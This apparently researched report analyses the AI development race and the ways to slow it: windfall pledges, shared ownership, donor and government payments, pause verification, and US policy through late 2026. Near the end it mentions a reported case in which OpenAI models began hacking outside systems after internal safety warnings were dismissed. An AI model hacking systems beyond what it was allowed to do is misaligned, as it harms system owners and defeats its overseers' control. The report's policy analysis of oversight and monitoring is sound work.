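The winner's shareholders would pay. Early on, a company's shareholders might accept the clause because their company probably won't win. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a company had a 1% chance of such profits and estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in today's value. That was roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) add that signing could improve a company's relations with employees, customers and governments.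 But if the company had a one-in-three chance of winning, the expected cost would be over $21 billion by the same calculation, so companies will be less willing to sign as their chances of winning grow.

The clause was meant to spread wealth and help people who lose their jobs to AI. Its schedule would do little to slow a race. If the winner in Gan's model gave a tenth of the prize to outsiders, each developer's hurdle would fall only from 8.3% to about 7.9%.

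A pledge big enough to slow the race would also weaken the incentive to innovate. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies always to gain by earning more, and under their schedule a company keeps at least half of each extra dollar. But a company could sign the pledge while the cost seemed remote and later have much less reason to invest. In Gan's model, halving the contested prize lengthens the takeoff period by 11 months, which delays the benefits of AI along with the dangers.

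### Larger pledges

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as it can be without being overtaken. In this version, developers care somewhat about the causes that receive the money. Each developer therefore gains something if a rival succeeds safely, and has less reason to take risks to overtake it.

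Take the earlier race with full enmity and a lead of 0.3, and suppose that developers value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep. Their formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to donate 80% of the prize, because it can then choose complete safety and still win. This is the best reason for a likely winner to sign such a pledge. But if the developers saw no value in the causes receiving the donations, losing would still be as bad for them as a disaster, and the leader's safety would stay at 0.3.

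Bova and colleagues also find that developers rarely want to back out once they learn who is ahead. A developer with a very large lead can be an exception. With a lead of 0.8, it would already choose a safety level of 0.8 and expect a payoff of 0.8, but an 80% pledge would reduce that payoff to 0.68. That developer could block the clause by refusing to sign, because the clause in this model is an assurance contract that needs every competitor's signature.

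Even a signed promise might not produce money. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could use accounting tricks to avoid paying or break the agreement, and Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The profits may also never arrive. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on Substack, argues that the first company to build AGI will not capture the windfall investors expect. It cites SpaceX, which owns xAI and told investors its target markets were worth $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that was for business applications, which according to the essay depend mostly on replacing white-collar workers.

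The windfall clause costs its signatories nothing if there is no windfall. But companies race for the profits they expect, so a pledge to share those profits could still slow them down if they believed that the profits would come and that the pledge would be kept. Persuading them that the profits will be smaller than they think might also work.

### Shared owners

Competing developers could also own parts of each other. Suppose the shareholders of each of the three developers in Gan's example swapped shares until they held two-thirds of their own company and a sixth of each rival. They would then gain half as much from their company beating a rival, and by Gan's formulas the risk would fall to just under 49%. If the same investors owned equal parts of all three companies and the managers served those investors, the developers would choose the common-rule speed, with a risk of 6%. These investors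 would gain nothing when one of their companies beat another, and they would bear all the losses from a catastrophe.

In a share swap, each developer gets shares in return for those it gives up. A likely winner gives up part of its expected profits, but it can ask for more of a rival's shares in return, so its owners exchange a risky income for a safer one.

Shared ownership reduces the pressure to race much less when only one company owns part of the other. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it would earn something if Anthropic won, but this gives Anthropic no reason to let Google win. Investors who owned shares in both companies would still have to persuade founders and managers not to race, and their pay and standing depend mostly on their own company.

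### Mergers and payments between rivals

A merger would remove a competitor. A likely winner might pay to buy out its closest pursuer, whose owners would trade an uncertain prize for a fixed sum. Gan's figure of 53% for two developers is only a rough guide, because that calculation assumes the third developer doesn't exist, whereas a merged company could pool its computing power and go faster. If each developer also brings its own hazard, a merger removes one source of danger but lowers the hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.5%.

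Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago Harris that policies could limit the number of competitors and also support the remaining ones, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. But in Polborn's 2025 model, which rests on different assumptions, two developers are slightly more dangerous than three.

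Mergers also concentrate power. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds large economies of scale in AI that may push the market toward fewer companies. If one company controlled the most capable systems, sharing its profits would not give anyone else a say in how it used them. Share swaps have a milder form of this problem, since owners who don't want their companies to race may not want them to compete on price either.

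Developers could instead pay a rival to slow down. In Gan's example, a developer that slows to the common-rule speed lowers its own expected payoff by about 0.1 and raises each rival's by about 0.5. One rival could pay it 0.2, and all three would be better off than in a full race. But each rival would prefer the other to pay, and the two would still race each other. Such payments could also break competition law, and might tempt companies to start racing just to be paid to stop.

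### An intermediary that charges for speed

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for developers to share computing power, data and some discoveries. Cooperation makes both developers more capable, which brings dangerous systems closer, so the intermediary would charge a fee equal to the expected harm. It would spend the fee on *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

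*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends that developers cooperate, specifically on safety research, to avoid a race to the bottom. Kapelko thinks such deals are rare because companies have to find matching resources, agree on who owns the results and check that the other side complies. An intermediary could handle these tasks more cheaply.

Suppose two developers are worth 100 each and a deal would make both worth 5% more, a joint gain of 10. They won't arrange it themselves if doing so costs 12. Suppose also that their value grows by 50% a year and that each year of safety research makes a disaster 6 percentage points less likely. By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings deployment forward by about 0.2 years and makes a disaster about 1.2 points more likely. If a disaster would cost 500, a fee equal to the added expected harm is 6, which still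 leaves each developer 2 better off. A likely winner would join because the deal makes it stronger.

But if a disaster would cost more than about 830, or roughly four times what the two developers are worth together, the fee exceeds the gain and they won't sign the deal. A more productive partnership would not help, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. For a catastrophe that threatened everyone, a fee equal to the harm could stop every deal, leaving the intermediary with no money for research.

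After their first deal, two developers might also bypass the intermediary to avoid the fee. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from later deals to deter them, since the industry is small. A bigger difficulty is that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. If the share of such research is above a certain level, arranging more deals can't make safety advance fast enough to keep up with capabilities. The plan also leaves the prize as large as before, so developers would have just as much reason to want to win.

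### Publishing findings immediately

Developers could also remove the contest by publishing everything they learn about making AI more capable as soon as they learn it. In Gan's model, nobody can then get ahead, because one developer's discovery moves all of them forward. Each developer also bears the full effect of its research on the shared danger. The developers slow to the common-rule speed, and the risk falls to 6%, compared with 12% if the prize doesn't depend on speed but findings stay private.

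This goes further than the disclosure Fudenberg and Koh favor, which would show rivals how capable an unreleased model is but not how to match it.

In practice, sharing would be imperfect. A three-month delay in publishing could give a developer a three-month head start, which in Gan's example raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%. A developer that kept its best findings private while reading everyone else's would have a similar advantage, so someone would have to check that companies published everything. Foreign developers, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the findings. If Chinese companies read American research without publishing their own, American companies would give away their lead to competitors with no obligation to slow down.

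The current leader would make most of the sacrifice, since it has the most to reveal. It might agree if it feared a catastrophe more than it valued its lead, or if its rivals were about to catch up anyway.

### Motives that money doesn't reach

Money can't compensate everyone for losing. A scientist who wants to be the first to build AGI can't share that distinction with a rival. A government that expects the winner to dominate it militarily is unlikely to accept a share of the profits in place of winning, and Tan's two competitors are states of this kind.

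Some developers also race because they think they are safer than their rivals. Tan calls the extra benefit they see in going first a "saviour premium", and finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. In the earlier example, suppose one side thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would want to go first even if the two sides split the profits equally, and it would want this more the more it feared a disaster. It would have less reason to hurry if its rival's AI became as safe as its own.

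## Can donors or governments pay for a developer's restraint?

Developers can share their winnings only if the likely winner agrees to pay. Donors and governments don't have to wait for a winner. They can use their own money in four ways:

- **Paying for delay:** covering what a developer loses by holding back.
- **Cheaper safety work:** funding research and tools that lower the safety tax for everyone.
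- **Computing power for a careful developer:** helping one company keep up while it spends more on safety.
- **Selective buying:** giving business only to developers that meet a safety standard.

### Paying for delay

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gets 3 if both are careful and 5 if it alone is careless. If a donor pays one developer more than 2 to be careful, that developer does best by being careful, whatever the rival does. But the rival then gets 5 by being careless and only 3 by being careful, so it will be careless.

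To make both developers careful, the donor has to pay each of them more than 2, or more than 4 in total. The developers would together gain 4 if both stopped racing, even without the payment, so the donor would be paying them to do something that benefits them.

In the stag hunt, a donor might not have to pay anything. Suppose it guarantees a payoff of 2.5 to any developer that is careful while its rival is not. A careful developer then gets 4 if its rival is careful and 2.5 if its rival is careless, while a careless developer gets 3 and 2 in the same cases. Both developers will therefore be careful, so the donor pays nothing. The guarantee works only if developers believe the donor could pay and someone can check which of them was careful.

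In Gan's race, a donor could fairly cheaply cover what one developer loses by slowing to the common-rule speed, but its rivals would slow only part of the way. Paying all three to slow down would cost far more because, by Gan's formulas, each would gain about 1.1 times its stake by speeding up while the other two kept to the limit. Matching that gain for all three would cost about 3.4 stakes, more than the prize they are competing for.

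### Cheaper safety work

Lowering the safety tax makes care more attractive to every developer, but it doesn't remove the reward for getting ahead. Suppose a developer gives up 2 points by being careful when its rival is careful too, and safety work accounts for 1 of them. If a donor paid for all of that work, the developer would get 4 points by being careful and still get 5 by racing.

Developers may also respond to better safety by going faster. Gan tested this by requiring all three developers to spend more of their computing power on safety research, while leaving them free to choose how much to spend on capability research:

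| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a 25% safety share, the risk in a race falls by about 21 percentage points. Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46% if the developers had kept capability research at 50%, so they cancel about a quarter of the benefit by racing faster. They race faster because a month's delay removes less danger when there is more safety knowledge, while a month's lead is worth as much as before.

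The same thing happens if a donor makes safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the developers kept to their old speed. But they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Gan's model probably exaggerates this response. Developers that spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research have nothing left for serving customers, and the model omits the income they would lose. Even so, the 25% requirement lowers the risk by slightly more than the 18 points achieved when one developer slows to the common-rule speed.

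A funder could limit the response by requiring developers not to expand capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a single developer under a regulator. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers and capability research stays at 50%, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. The developer does more of the safety work early, because knowledge gained then protects against all the later danger.

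Gan finds that it is cheaper to take that computing power from capability research than from customers if the research uses more than about 64% of the total. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### Computing power for a careful developer

A donor might prefer to help a careful company win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this by varying the price developers pay for computing power. Each developer decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize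 and every developer loses *d*.

A developer that spends *X<sub>p</sub>* on performance and *X<sub>s</sub>* on safety gets:

- performance: *p* = *B* · *X<sub>p</sub>*<sup>β</sup>
- safety: *s* = *A* · *X<sub>s</sub>*<sup>α</sup> / *p*<sup>θ</sup>

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means a 10% risk. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

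Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 10% risk buys four times as much computing power for each purpose. Its performance doubles, and its risk falls to about 7% if θ is 0.5 but rises to about 14% if θ is 1.5.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. A public programme that made computing power cheaper for every developer could therefore increase or reduce the danger. Jensen and colleagues also note that researchers know much less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does.

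A subsidy for one developer always works in this model if it is large enough and a disaster would do developers some harm. Rivals can then hardly compete, so the recipient can concentrate on safety. The subsidy would also give the recipient a lead that is almost impossible to overcome. The result no longer strictly holds if the recipient values better performance for its own sake. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the recipient uses it to race.

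The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on who gets it. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other at performance work, and the funder halves the price for one of the two. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is safer, because a wider gap would push it to take risks. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive one is safer, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it to cut corners. At the highest values of θ in these examples, subsidising neither is safest.

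Helping the more safety-minded developer is not reliably safer either. Jensen and colleagues consider two ways in which a developer could be more safety-minded:

| The developer | When helping it is safer than helping its rival | When it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks safety is harder to achieve | Its rival thinks safety is very easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster | The two differ only somewhat, or either can cause a disaster |
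| Thinks a disaster would cost it more | Some cases, mostly when θ is high | Many cases, especially when θ is low |

A developer that fears a disaster will not give up much safety to keep pace with a subsidised rival. A less worried developer will cut safety if its rival gets a subsidy, but may spend more on safety if a subsidy puts it well ahead. A donor can therefore sometimes reduce the danger by subsidising the less worried developer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety.

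Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them, and developers in their model choose only once. The results are still evidence against simply backing whichever company seems somewhat more responsible. It is also not obvious which company that is, since OpenAI paused twice in 2026 before Anthropic announced its delay.

### Buying only from careful developers

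A government can also reward careful developers by dividing a contract equally among those that meet its standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer facing a careless rival would get the whole contract by being careful, so it will qualify if the contract is worth more than 1 to it. If both are careful, each gets half, so the contract has to be worth more than 4 for each to prefer care to racing. For values between 1 and 4, one developer qualifies and the other races. To make both careful, the government would need to offer as much as a donor paying them directly, but it would get the contracted work in return.

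Private customers put weaker pressure on developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost of the AI model's mistakes. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, but the AI company may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Minimum standards raise safety investment, though strict ones could drive the AI company out of the market.

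Tsoy deals with everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Governments sometimes use their buying power for purposes other than encouraging caution. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neither standard requires developers to slow down. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions.

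### Public computing power and public laboratories

Most public programmes lower costs for researchers instead of paying companies to wait. Since January 2024, a US National Science Foundation pilot has given researchers computing power, data and AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Published research of this kind can help all developers, though Gan's results suggest they would use part of the benefit to go faster.

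Some proposals go further and call for a public laboratory, often modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. The European Commission made that comparison in February 2025 when it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Jensen and colleagues' result about cheaper computing power applies to these centres because they would give companies and researchers more computing power.

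A public laboratory that tried to build the most capable AI would add a competitor, and adding a competitor raises the risk in Gan's main example. A laboratory that replaced private developers would remove competitors, and one that did only safety research would lower the safety tax without adding a competitor.

### OpenAI's donors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In 2017, it asked the grantmaker Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered $30 million over three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant more by this partnership than by the work the money would fund.

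The published terms did not limit how fast OpenAI could develop AI. Open Philanthropy's influence came from the board seat and the possibility of renewing the grant. It planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

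People disagreed about what Open Philanthropy had bought. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were mainly lending each other credibility. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and added that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member makes.

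OpenAI needed more money than its donors were giving before Open Philanthropy's three-year grant ended. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations, plus credits and discounts for computing power. In 2019, it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI, so it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's grant was $10 million a year, so OpenAI would have lost little without it. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

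Investors then set conditions that weakened OpenAI's original structure. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* cites reports that investors could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and removed the limit on investors' profits.

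OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out in its *November update* that, under the original plan, the company's directors would at best have had to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened and, without paying OpenAI, got it to agree to put its mission first on safety matters and to let a safety committee halt releases.

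One donor, Elon Musk, went to court to enforce conditions on his gift. He claimed that OpenAI had misused the $38 million he gave to support a research lab working for humanity's benefit (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*, 2026). In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case leaves open whether a donor could enforce such a condition, but it suggests that a donor should put it in writing and act quickly if the company breaks it.

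### Anthropic's early backers

Anthropic sold shares instead of asking for donations. Its first funding round raised $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) said would pay for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led that round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next one, which raised $580 million. Anthropic also lists Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among that round's investors.

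The money helped create Anthropic, one of the fastest AI developers in the world, so it reduced the danger only if Anthropic's safety example outweighs the effect of its speed.

A donor's shares can also pass to owners who may not share its concern about safety. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares to pay creditors, and one of the buyers was an Abu Dhabi state fund. A donor that wants lasting influence therefore needs rules in the company's charter or a contract.

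### What restraint would cost today

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a six-week delay cost it only 1% of its revenue over those six weeks, it would lose about $80 million.

| Sum | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's fund for alignment research | £15 million (about $20 million) | 3 hours |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $30 million | 4 hours |
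| 1% of six weeks' revenue | About $80 million | 10 hours |
| All cash donations to OpenAI | $137 million | 18 hours |
| Anthropic's first two funding rounds | $704 million | 4 days |

A large donor could still cover a loss of 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but a delay that cost 10% for a year would come to almost $7 billion at the current rate. Moving computing power from customers to safety would also be expensive. In Gan's example, customers give up 11.5% of services. If Anthropic lost the same share of its revenue, it would lose about $2 billion a quarter.

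Lost revenue is only a rough measure of what a donor would have to pay. Using the spare machines to serve customers would reduce the developer's loss, but losing its lead could cost it much more than the sales it missed during the delay. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its November delay, so a donor that had offered compensation might have paid for a loss that investors did not expect.

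The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money than earlier donors. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the foundation has assets of roughly $130 billion and shares all but one of its board members with the company. Most of those assets are OpenAI shares. If OpenAI lost value by slowing down, the foundation would have less money to compensate anyone. If the foundation paid a rival to slow down, it would have a conflict of interest.

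### When money for caution buys speed

A safety grant may not increase spending on safety. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safety and a donor gives it $60 million for that purpose. The company can cut its own contribution to $40 million and use the $60 million it saves to build more capable models. The donor could prevent this by requiring total safety spending of $160 million, but would have to know what the company had planned to spend.

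Computing power is just as easy to redirect, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Even a company's public promises about computing power can be hard to rely on. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team in charge of that research less than a year later.

Payments for delay also reward developers for exaggerating how fast they would otherwise go. A company that already plans three months of testing could threaten to release its model immediately, and the donor would then pay for a delay that was going to happen anyway. Some companies might prepare a reckless release to make the threat convincing. Something similar happened under a UN-backed carbon market, where some chemical plants produced more of a powerful greenhouse gas so that they could earn credits by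 destroying it.

This problem is worse if, as Jensen and colleagues' results suggest, subsidies sometimes do more good when they go to the less careful company. A donor that openly chose recipients on that basis would give every company a reason to look careless. Paying any company that meets a fixed standard avoids this, but some of the money would go to companies that would have met the standard anyway.

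Even paying a developer for honest safety work can provoke a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish evidence that its AI is dangerous. The warning helps other people protect themselves, but a rival may see it as a sign of a possible technical advance and speed up to compete. In the model, advanced developers have more to lose from this, so they publish fewer of their findings.

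A reward for warnings brings out more of them and also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. In Ding's example, the effects are:

| Reward for a warning | Dangerous findings published | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.7 | 13% | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
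| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.08 |

A modest reward roughly doubles the benefit of warnings, but a large one makes an accident more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

Ding finds that the donor can do better by paying the same reward for confidential reports as for public warnings. Confidential reports reach fewer of the people who could use the information, but the rival doesn't see them. With a reward of 3.25, also paying for confidential reports cuts the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

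## How could all developers be held to one limit?

Under a common rule, nobody has to compensate developers for falling behind, because they all slow down together. But in Gan's race, each developer would gain by speeding up while the others kept to the limit, so somebody has to enforce it. Inspectors need something they can measure, and they have to detect cheating before it produces a useful lead. The penalty has to outweigh whatever a developer still gains by cheating. Competitors that set the limit themselves also need legal permission to agree on it.

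The fine needed to deter a violation depends on how often inspectors catch violations. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer that breaks the rule gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be at least 4, which is more than the developer gets by complying. If they catch 90%, a fine of about 2.2 is enough. But no fine will deter a developer that expects cheating to put it beyond any regulator's reach, so inspectors have to stop that developer before it can use its new model.

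### What to measure

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes four kinds of limit that the US government could impose on American companies:

| Limit | Example | What auditors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That no machines train or improve models | Companies can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computing power | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
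| Older models for research | AI research uses only models trained at least nine months ago | Which work counts as AI research | Exceptions for safety work could become loopholes |
| Risk ceiling | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The risk itself | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

Auditors can count chips and see what they are running, but will struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all the work, and its competitors would get the benefit. The group would start with a share of about 5%, in case companies misuse it, and raise it to about 25% once the system works.

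A risk ceiling gives companies more useful incentives. A company could stay under it by choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves, and it could go faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But the limit depends on judgment, which a government could abuse to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is a reason to take that risk seriously. The AI Futures Project first called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. By December, Lifland was arguing against pacing companies this way for now, and preferred a cap on the computing power they use for AI research.

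### How long can a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how quickly inspectors have to detect cheating if two governments agree to pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind. If it secretly resumed development while the leader stayed paused, it would catch up in 12 months.

Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and restarts its own program. If the probability of timely detection is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so both governments will comply if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

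Inspectors who have 12 months can reach 32% with only about a 3% chance of detection each month. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors then have less time and have to work harder, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Chance of detection needed each month | Cost of monitoring to each government |
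|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 1.80 |

Each government gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5. That cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement can't last beyond that point.

This date is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the governments would never sign. If a government needed two months to restart its program after discovering a violation, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If both governments promised to do equal amounts of safety research, the agreement would extend to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

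The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, far longer than any of these periods. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the reason the follower's catch-up time shrinks. Each government would then have to find any chips the other had hidden.

Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. In Gan's analysis, governments would not sign an agreement with such a rival unless monitoring became cheaper. The leading American companies are also closely matched, but their government can place auditors inside all of them and punish any company that cheats without restarting the race.

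Gan's 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter a government that weighs the risk of being caught, but one that cheats anyway would succeed about two times in three. To catch 90% of such attempts in time, each government would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring from the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The payoffs are invented. When Gan replaces the mild risks in them with the much higher ones from the main takeoff scenario, a new race is at first so dangerous that a threat to restart racing isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If all that mattered was who built the most powerful system first, a cheating follower in the main example would gain little, because the leader would still finish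 before it.

### What the United States had agreed by December 2026

As of December 2026, American companies had no common limit on the speed of AI development. According to Newsday (2026), an order that President Trump signed in the spring or summer set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask it to slow development yet. One signatory said that the idea works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not simply a staff protest against their employers.

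The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems
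2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord has no legal force and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, an internal team can find a problem without being able to make the company act on it.

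The accord could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because outside auditors would already know the companies' systems. Its text allows for the possibility that the measures will become law.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed a law with penalties and limits in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its main parts:

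- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed organizations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would have roughly the same access as employees.
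- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
- **Pacing:** the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He supports the assessments, tests and evaluators but wants a longer wait. He is also more optimistic than Amodei about using caps on research computing power for pacing.

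Regulators could measure the waiting period, use evaluators to detect violations, and block a model before a company could benefit from cheating. They would also have to decide when one model is "significantly" more capable than another. A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many improvements, each too small to count.

The proposal has limited support in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

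### Competition law

Companies that don't want to wait for Congress could try to agree on a limit themselves, but American competition law restricts what they may agree to. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges, and their victims can claim three times their losses.

Courts usually tolerate shared safety standards. They weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law requires them to do this for organizations that develop standards. So AI companies could probably agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, report incidents or secure their models, as long as they don't use the standard to shut out competitors. They can also share safety research.

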